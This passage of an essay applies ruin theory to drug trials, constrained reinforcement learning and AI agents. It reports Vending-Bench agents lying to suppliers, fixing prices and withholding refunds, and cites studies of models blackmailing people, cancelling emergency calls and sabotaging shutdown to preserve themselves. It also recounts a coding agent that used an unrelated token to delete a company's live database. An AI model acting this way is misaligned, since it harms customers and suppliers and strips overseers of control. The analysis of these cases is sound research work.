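Since no outcome on this scale can score below −1, a death counts at most as much as one cure scored at +1. Lowering the value of a cure to 0.01 would make 100 cures balance a death, but a medicine that kills one patient in 1,000 and cures the rest would still add about 9 points to the account per 1,000 patients.

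Riou and colleagues test their algorithm on three arms whose odds show where the logic leads. Read as medicines, with an account of 9, they look like this:

| Medicine | Harms per 1,000 patients | Cures per 1,000 patients | Change in the account | Chance of ruin if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 500 | +100 | 13% |
| Second | 50 | 100 | +50 | 0.2% |
| Third | 600 | 400 | −200 | certain |

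The second medicine is the safest for the account, and the first raises it fastest. A good policy in this model therefore starts with the second to build up a reserve, then switches to the first. The first medicine would harm about 8,000 of the 20,000 simulated patients if all of them received it, compared with 1,000 for the second.

The algorithm works as Riou and colleagues intended. It went to ruin in 4.5% of 200 simulated trials, compared with 10% for a standard bandit algorithm and 30% for another. With 200 trials, the difference between 4.5% and the 6.4% benchmark above is within chance. These figures measure how often a trial avoided ruin, but not how many patients the medicine harmed.

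The move from caution to boldness occurs in more than one algorithm. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that an agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of its chance of survival. The budget required shrinks as the end approaches. In the survival bandit, each patient can lower the account by at most 1, so once the account exceeds the number of patients still to come, it can't run out and the threshold no longer protects any of them.

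### How real trials stop

Large clinical trials don't keep such an account. An independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no stake in the medicine, reviews the results at intervals and advises whether to continue, while doctors and patients usually don't know who is taking what. The committee typically has separate rules for benefit, harm and futility (when the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end).

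The rules for stopping a trial early are deliberately stricter for benefit than for harm. One widely used rule allows an early stop for benefit only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 times, while committees often act on weaker evidence of harm. Strong results on one measure don't automatically raise the amount of harm that a committee will tolerate on another. Its members may weigh the two against each other, but they have to do so openly and case by case.

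In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats that predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats. An account that gained a point each time a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats would have risen with almost every patient. In 1989 the monitoring board found that people on two of the drugs were dying more often than people on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

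The placebo group matters as much as the separate rules. Real trials compare a medicine with what happens without it, while the account compares it with zero. If 70% of patients would recover anyway and a medicine lowers that to 60%, the account still gains 20 points per 100 patients. A bandit algorithm would detect the problem if "no medicine" were one of its arms, but the stopping threshold would not help it do so.

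The model also leaves out futility if a patient who doesn't change scores 0. A medicine that does nothing then never moves the account, so it is perfectly safe by the model's standard. Riou and colleagues quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that recommends early stopping partly to spare patients "the unnecessary risk of an ineffective investigational treatment".

If a trial counts harms separately, so that cures can't offset them, any medicine with some risk leads to ruin given enough patients. If a medicine causes serious side effects in 1% of patients, a limit of 10 would stop its trial after about 1,000 people, however many lives the medicine had saved. Committees avoid this by comparing the rate of harm with the comparison group's rate instead of setting a fixed limit.

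### Summed costs in constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning seems to remove the problem, because the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separately counted cost below a set limit. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, describe a robot that earns reward for getting closer to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. No amount of progress can cancel a collision. In symbols, the agent solves

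maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the limit, and the sums run over one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still use it to define which policies are acceptable.

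The E is an average over episodes, so quiet episodes can again offset violent ones. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, and a policy causes a fatal crash once in 1,000 episodes. Even if the designer scores the crash at 10,000, it adds only 10 to the average. The policy stays within the limit, with 15 points per episode to spare for minor scrapes.

The highest crash rate that passes is the limit divided by the score, here one in 400. To lower it to one in a million, the designer would have to score a crash at 25 million. In practice the score sets how often crashes may happen, though it looks like a judgement of how bad a crash is. If each collision scores 1, a limit of 25 allows 25 collisions in every episode.

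Many formulations also discount, so later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 10,000-point crash would enter the sum as about 66 points if it happened at step 500.

Summing is right for some costs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy saved at one moment can be used later, so only the total matters, as with money. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise treats limits on the total as suitable for energy and other resources, but calls limits at every step "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance".

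Even so, a limit on average battery use is too weak. A car can easily meet it if it uses half its battery on most trips and runs flat on one trip in 20. The driver needs total use to stay within the battery's capacity on every trip.

Offsetting can also happen during training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the known guarantees for a leading family of algorithms allow "error cancellations", in which a round well inside the limit makes up for one that breaks it. Such an algorithm can score well on safety even if it breaks the limit in half its rounds. The paper gives an algorithm whose total violation, with no credit for good rounds, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is a real improvement when the limit is on something like energy use, but it is of limited use when a violation is a fatal crash, because the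 total may still grow without end.

The same effect occurs in training language models. Safe RLHF, a method for training a model on human judgements of helpfulness and harm, limits the expected harm score of the model's answers. A very safe answer has a negative score, so it can offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of such training. It proposes replacing every negative score with zero before averaging, so that the average can be zero only if every answer is safe. With that change, only a few answers in each batch remained unsafe.

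### Other limits, and what they give up

A designer can apply the limit at every step instead of to the total. But an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do can't know which of them respect the limit. Since "ensuring safety is unrealistic" without prior knowledge, As and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a set of policies already known to be safe and works outwards from them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee with high probability that no policy the agent tries during learning breaks its limits, provided it begins with one that stays strictly inside them. For driving, their example of such a policy is a cautious rule-based controller that avoids collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. An agent without such a policy has to find one, and will break the limits a bounded number of times while it does.

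Li and colleagues limit the expected cost at each step, averaged over everything that might happen, so a policy can achieve "zero violation" and still sometimes crash. If a crash costs 1 and the limit at each step is 0.01, a policy that crashes at a given step in one episode out of 1,000 stays within the limit. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires the cost to stay below the limit with probability one. This rules out such crashes, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action. Gaussian noise, which As and colleagues use to model disturbances to their system, has no upper bound, so very few actions under it have exactly zero chance of ending badly.

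Another option is to limit the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. This avoids the problem of scoring, since one crash counts as one violation however bad it is. But Wachi and colleagues describe the resulting optimization problem as very hard to solve directly, and most researchers replace the probability with something easier, such as the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is never smaller than the probability, so keeping it under a limit keeps the probability under the same limit, but this can be far too strict. An agent that spends 50 steps in an unsafe area in one of every 100 episodes has a 1% chance of violation per episode but averages 0.5 unsafe steps.

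A limit per episode can also allow a high risk of a crash over a long deployment. At a rate of one crash in 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one crash over 1,000 episodes is 63%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a crash, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a street.

For medical decisions, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends a limit on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the average harm over the worst cases, say the worst 1% of episodes. The policy with a 10,000-point crash once in 1,000 episodes scores 1,000 on this measure, which fails a limit of 25. That limit tolerates at most one crash in 40,000 episodes, compared with one in 400 under the plain average. Averaging over the worst 1% still hides crashes rarer than that. To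 rule them out, a designer has to look further into the tail, where there is less data.

The designer can also give each kind of harm its own budget, as Li and colleagues do with a separate limit for each constraint. Then saving energy can't offset a collision. Of these methods, this is the closest to the separate rules of a clinical trial. But somebody has to set every limit, there may be no useful policy that meets them all, and the averaging within each budget is the same as before.

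### The defence: every policy trades harm for benefit

The obvious reply is that trading harms against benefits is unavoidable. A regulator who approves a medicine knows that it will injure some patients, and a company that sends a robot into a street accepts some risk to people there. Giving harm infinite weight doesn't help, because it gives no way to rank the delivery robot's two routes when both carry some risk. On this view, the running account only makes explicit the weighing of harm against benefit that every other method leaves implicit.

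Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, give an agent a fixed penalty for ruin, which they can raise or lower. They note that if the odds were known, maximising gains minus this penalty would be equivalent to maximising gains under a cap on the probability of ruin. A cap therefore implies a penalty for ruin, even if whoever set the cap never specified one.

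Their simulations also show that caution often doesn't reduce the final budget. With no penalty, their agent survived 35% of the time and finished with an average budget of 1.49. A penalty of 100 raised survival to 74% and the average budget to 1.84, because an agent that survives keeps earning. The trade-off appeared only when the penalty rose to 1,000, which reduced the average budget to 1.74 and raised survival by one more percentage point, a gain that may be noise in 1,000 runs.

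So the defence is right about choosing a policy in advance. Choosing between the first and second medicines in the table means judging how many cures are worth one harm, even if nobody states the number. If a harm outweighs about 1.14 cures, the second medicine is better. Otherwise, the first is better.

This doesn't mean a past cure should count as credit against later harms. If a harm always has the same weight relative to a cure, the better medicine for patient 101 depends on what it is likely to do for that patient, and the outcomes of the first 100 matter only as evidence of the odds. In the survival bandit, the running total of cures minus harms matters too, so two patients with the same prospects can receive different medicines because earlier patients were lucky. The total is also poor evidence of the odds, because +20 could come from 60 cures and 40 harms or from 5,010 cures and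 4,990 harms.

### The assumptions that survive the move to patients

In a drug trial, recoveries don't make up for harms, and this is the most serious problem with the bankroll analogy. Two of its other assumptions also fail. Patients' possible losses can't be reduced to one number until someone decides how a death compares with a cure, and the person who chooses the medicine is not the person it harms. The running total includes only harms that somebody records, and some side effects appear years after a trial has ended.

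The ruin barrier is known if an ethics committee or another authority sets it beforehand. Doctors can learn the odds, but only by giving the new medicine to people it may harm, a risk Ferguson's bettor never had to take. They can divide the stakes across patients, though not within one, and can begin with a low dose in a few volunteers.

A trial should therefore follow two financial rules. It should keep stakes small while the odds are unknown, by enrolling few patients at first, and it should fix its stopping point before it starts. The Kelly criterion doesn't apply, because it raises stakes as the bankroll grows on the basis that past winnings can cover future losses, and past recoveries can't make up for later harms.

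## A solvent shop with harms its balance does not show: Vending-Bench

The drug trial's account at least recorded the harms, though cures could cancel them. A shop's bank balance leaves out most harms. When a shopkeeper lies to a supplier to get a discount, or doesn't pay a refund he owes, his balance ends up higher.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated shop called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which language models often stay solvent while causing harm that the shop's balance does not show. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, restocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some wholesalers try to cheat the agent, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds.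 The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

### When the shop goes bankrupt

The machine's site costs $2 a day. An agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is bankrupt, and the run ends. The agent therefore has the exact location of the ruin barrier. It can't stay solvent by doing nothing, because its starting balance of $500 covers 250 days of fees and the run would end on day 261.

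The insurer from the first section collects steady premiums and pays out claims at random. The shop does the opposite, with steady costs and irregular income, but the method for the gambler's ruin still works. Suppose the machine makes a profit of $20 on one day in five, at random, and nothing on the other days. Count the money in units of $2, and let r be the probability that the shop ever becomes one unit poorer than it is now. On four days in five it is there by evening. On the remaining day it ends nine units richer, and would have to lose ten units to get there. So

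r = 0.8 + 0.2 r¹⁰

which gives r ≈ 0.832. A shop with $100 in the bank ever runs out of money with probability r⁵⁰, about one in 10,000. With the full $500 the chance is negligible.

So bad luck rarely closes a profitable shop, and agents fail mostly through their own decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original benchmark, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, saw the $2 fee still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

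Stronger models stay far from bankruptcy. On Andon Labs' leaderboard of September 2026, the ten best models all averaged more than $7,300 over five runs, with too little variation between runs for any to have ended at zero. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best model's result.

### The solo test and the arena

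Andon Labs also runs an arena where several agents operate machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and transfer money, but each is scored separately. News reports about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, confused the arena with the solo test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the model's record average of $11,182 as the result of "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times (2026) also says the figure came from the contest with two rival models.

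Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the $11,182 as a solo result, from runs with no competitors to cheat. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports the solo and arena tests separately. In the July arena round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in the arena, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

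The agents could buy drinks for $1.50, and Sol began the price-fixing by proposing that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day, and Sol complained to the management, asking for a penalty or disqualification. Every message to the management got the same automatic reply, and nobody intervened.

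Opus 5 then proposed that the machines sell different products. It turned down another price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels. Later it offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable items. It broke an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell Kimi for a week.

The number of these broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. An agent that breaks a price-fixing deal deceives its rivals, but its customers pay less. If Opus 5 had kept every agreement, it would have scored perfectly on this measure while overcharging its customers.

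### Misconduct from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 4.6 earned about $8,000 in the solo test in early 2026. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In the arena it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so.

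Opus 5 ignored customers' emails rather than lie to them about refunds, reasoning in one run that this saved money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried no clear penalty. Over six arena games it paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance, so Opus 5 gained very little by withholding refunds.

*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing wholesaler that its current supplier charged $1.00, a price that supplier had refused to give it. The wholesaler matched the $1.00 price.

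The table sets solo earnings beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported in both tests.

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; ignored refund requests; joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels; lied about refunds |
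| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Joined cartels; lied to suppliers and customers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; rejected collusion |

The two models with the cleanest records are at the top and bottom of the table, so misconduct predicts earnings poorly here. Agents may still gain by lying in particular negotiations, as Opus 5.5 did with the sodas, but the best result so far came from a model that, according to Andon Labs, did not lie.

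### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. It still joined price cartels, though less often. Andon Labs found none of the deception or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in other recent Claude models.

Andon Labs lists causes other than honesty for Opus 4.8's weaker results, all of them mistakes an honest agent could have avoided. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It paid suppliers roughly twice as much and often left the machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when set to reason for less time, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

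Results for Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, also show that a business's balance can be a poor guide to its conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five arena games, yet it finished those games behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

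### Whether the models believed in the shop

The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. An agent that behaves badly for this reason might treat real customers honestly.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it expected the simulation to punish it, and Andon Labs concludes that the model's restraint came more from fear of consequences than from ethics. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, but it did lie and fix prices. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, whether or not it is the most harmful.

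Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect of this kind in a different test. Models were given control of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test. This comparison relies on the model's own statements about its beliefs, so it shows a correlation more than a cause. Still, the results suggest that a simulation can make a model look safer than it is.

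Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that language models can. He and his colleagues accept that the benchmark is better at providing individual observations than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

In real shops, by contrast, customers have exploited the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), carried out with Andon Labs, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Later, a Claude agent running a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

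Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that AI agents ran in company offices. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real businesses. Eight of the businesses on its page had made no more than four sales each and were losing money. It appears to be harder to earn money from real customers than from simulated ones, which brings agents closer to bankruptcy and makes their temptation to cheat harder to study.

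### What a broken agreement costs

A hypothetical shop can follow one of two policies. The ruthless policy earns $11,000 a year and breaks 11 lawful agreements with suppliers and customers. The honest policy earns $7,000 a year and breaks none.

A designer who wants to discourage broken promises can charge the agent a penalty for each one and add everything up:

score = balance − 300 × (broken agreements)

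The ruthless policy scores 11,000 − 3,300 = 7,700, which still beats the honest policy's 7,000. The score is a weighted sum, so the penalty acts as a price for each broken agreement. The two policies tie at a price of 4,000/11, or about $364. At $400 the honest policy wins by 7,000 to 6,600, but if the ruthless policy earns another $500, it wins again with 7,100. A fixed price therefore deters broken agreements only while it exceeds the extra profit from breaking them.

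The designer can instead set a minimum standard that a policy must meet before its earnings count. If the standard is "no broken agreements", the ruthless policy fails however much it earns. The separate cost limit in constrained reinforcement learning is a standard of this kind.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a compromise that the designer might prefer. For example, a middle policy that earns $8,500 and breaks five agreements beats the honest policy only if the penalty per broken agreement is below $300, and beats the ruthless policy only if the penalty is above about $417. No penalty makes it the best of the three, but a limit of five broken agreements selects it.

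A floor that limits broken agreements has weaknesses too. If the limit is five, an agent has no reason to prefer four broken agreements to five, so it will break the fifth for one extra dollar. A limit of zero may be impossible for any policy to meet, since a supplier's bankruptcy can force even an honest shop to break a promise to a customer. An agent can also stay within the limit by refusing to make any agreements. Someone also has to count the violations. Andon Labs counted lies by reading the models' private reasoning, which the suppliers never saw.

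Strict priority ranks policies by broken agreements first and uses earnings only to settle ties. It always produces a ranking, even when every policy breaks something. But the agent will give up any amount of profit for the smallest reduction in harm. If one policy has a 1.0% chance of breaking an agreement and earns nothing, and another has a 1.1% chance and earns $11,000, the agent picks the first. Combining strict priority with a floor avoids this, because the agent then treats all levels of harm within the limit as equally acceptable and chooses among them by earnings.

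When outcomes are certain, a large enough penalty can have the same effect as strict priority. If no policy can earn more than $63,000, a penalty of $100,000 per broken agreement outweighs anything the agent could gain by breaking one. But a 1% chance of breaking an agreement carries an expected penalty of only $1,000, so the agent will take that risk for $1,001.

If harm can take any value on a continuous scale, no single score can exactly represent strict priority for avoiding harm over making a profit, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Each level of harm would need its own range of scores, from the lowest profit to the highest, with no overlap between ranges. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

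### One reward or several

Designers of reinforcement learning agents disagree about how much this matters. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs to see, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. Silver and his colleagues also argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals or an aversion to risk.

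A more general argument supports using a single number. An agent with several goals still has to choose one action, so it needs a way to settle conflicts between the goals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices under risk satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number.

One of those conditions, continuity, rules out strict priority. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would not accept any chance of a death in return for money rejects that condition, so the theorem does not apply to them.

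In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue that a single reward fails to explain some aspects of natural and artificial intelligence. They also argue that even where it produces intelligent behaviour, it carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical conduct. They favour agents that keep a separate reward for each objective.

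Separate rewards still require a choice between goals, but they let people see that choice and change it. Someone who sees only a score of 7,700 can't tell whether the agent earned $11,000 and broke 11 agreements or earned $7,700 and broke none. With both figures, a manager who decides that a penalty of $300 per broken agreement was too low can compare the policies again with a different penalty, or set a floor, without running the shop for another year.

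TechRepublic recommends that companies using such agents set explicit minimum standards, including no false claims to suppliers, no price coordination and no refusal of valid refunds. The instructions in Vending-Bench contain none of these, so the benchmark shows how models behave when their operator sets only one goal.

### Whose ruin counts

The seventh assumption of ruin theory is that whoever bets is the one ruined, which gives a gambler a strong reason to be careful. In Vending-Bench, bankruptcy ends the agent's run, but the agent's lies and unpaid refunds cost suppliers and customers money. An agent can therefore avoid its own ruin without limiting the harm it does to other people.

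Giving an agent the rule that keeps a gambler from staking everything can make this worse. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and its operator plans to switch it off after day 200, with 165 days left in the year. If the agent counts only lost income, it will accept any penalty below $4,950 to keep running. If it treats being switched off as ruin, with a value of minus infinity, no finite penalty will deter it from hurting someone to avoid shutdown.

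A designer could make the agent indifferent to being switched off by crediting it with the $4,950 when the operator does so. If the credit is larger, the agent gains by provoking a shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) finds that no simple version of this approach gives the behaviour people want. For instance, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its off switch working.

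Several teams have tested whether language models protect themselves at other people's expense. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), Mohamadi and Yavari put 11 models in a simulation where agents need resources to survive. An agent can draw on a permitted supply, cooperate with other agents, or tap a forbidden supply that humans depend on. Some models left the forbidden supply alone, some exploited it, and the rest changed their behaviour with the circumstances. Many broke the rule more often when resources were scarce. Adding a mechanism that simulated guilt and satisfaction reduced the violations.

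*The PacifAIst Benchmark* (Herrador, 2025) tests whether a model puts human safety ahead of its own survival and goals. Eight models responded to 700 written scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose human safety most often, in about 90% of cases, and GPT-5 least often, in about 79%. The models only answered questions, and a model may behave differently when it can take actions.

In an extreme version of the test in *Agentic Misalignment*, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues stress that they deliberately made the scenario artificial, with few options besides harm and failure. In the blackmail test, instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail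 rate from 96% to 37%. Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some apparent self-preservation may come from the task itself. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program despite instructions not to interfere, up to 97% of the time in certain conditions. Google DeepMind researchers who examined an earlier version of the experiment suspected that these instructions conflicted with the order to complete the problems. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took precedence over finishing, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues found that other models, tested later, still resisted under clear instructions.

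The DeepMind fix is a written instruction that gives obeying shutdown strict priority over the task. It makes sense here because shutdown is easy to recognise and obeying it only leaves some maths unfinished. It also avoids leading the agent to see its own end as a loss.

### The assumptions a vending machine meets

If only money counts, Vending-Bench satisfies almost all of the seven assumptions. The balance is one number that the agent can check at any time, later sales make up for earlier losses, and the rules define the ruin barrier exactly. The agent can order as little as it likes, so it can learn what sells by stocking small quantities. The financial rule that still applies is the insurer's, which is to hold a reserve and not commit so much to one order that a fraudulent supplier could close the shop. That rule would have helped the Opus 4.8 run that paid $9,000 for a membership.

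Most of the assumptions fail for everyone else the shop affects. The harms to a cheated supplier, an unpaid customer and an overcharged one don't add up to one number unless somebody puts a price on each. These harms don't appear in the agent's balance, its profits don't compensate the people harmed, and no amount of lying bankrupts it. The assumption that the bettor bears the ruin also fails, so a larger reserve protects only the agent. Those other people need their own floor, enforced by somebody other than the agent.

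## A database deleted in nine seconds: a barrier the agent could not see

The vending-machine agents could check their balance at any time, and they knew exactly when unpaid fees would close the shop. An agent that works on a company's computer systems often has neither advantage. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. For about two days, nobody could tell the company whether it would recover the last three months of its data.

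### From Friday afternoon to Monday

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for tests, when it found a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

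To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, Railway's system accepted the token without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. According to Crane, the volume had held both the live database and its backups.

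The newest other copy was three months old, so PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

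More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### Checking the founder's account

Railway confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a live volume. The API carried out such requests immediately, with no way to undo them.

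Crane is the source for why the agent made the deletion. He published the agent's own explanation, which said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked for its reasons afterwards writes a plausible answer that may not match what led to the request. Neither account explains how the agent arrived at that particular volume.

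Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that Railway did not make this choice obvious. The token in this case had access to the whole account. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane accepts part of the blame, calling it his company's mistake to have kept a key to its live systems on its own computer.

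Reports also disagree on the date. Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which makes it 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted and how much data was recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery after two days. Crane's own post says he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the company has all its data back, while PC Gamer reports only that Railway recovered a more recent backup.

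### A reserve in the same place as the data

Backups are a company's reserve against losing its data. A larger bankroll protects a gambler because he has to lose it one unit at a time. Backups work the same way only if a single accident can't destroy several of them.

Suppose each storage volume has a 1% chance of being destroyed by accident in a given year. A company that keeps its database and ten backups in one volume has a 1% chance of losing everything that year, the same as if it had no backups. If it keeps one backup in a second volume, and accidents to the two volumes are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is one in 10,000.

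A token with access to the whole account also weakens that protection. If a fifth of the accidents come from a person or agent using such a token to delete both volumes, the chance of losing both is about one in 500.

Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though Crane describes the warning as buried. A copy kept in the same volume lets a developer undo a faulty update to the data, but it is useless if the volume is deleted. Crane goes too far when he argues that such a copy protects against nothing that matters.

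Crane's reserve of backups was larger than he feared. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a hardware failure or natural disaster. Within a few days, Crane went from believing that he had recent backups to believing that his only copy was three months old, and then got his recent data back. Unlike a bettor, who can see his bankroll on a screen, a company learns whether a backup works only by restoring it, so it has to practise restoring its data before it needs to.

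In July 2025 something similar happened to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's agent had direct access to the live database and disobeyed an explicit order, whereas the PocketOS agent was working on a test system and had to find a token first. But Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data from copies they had reason to think were gone. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating developers' test databases from live ones.

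### What the request did not show

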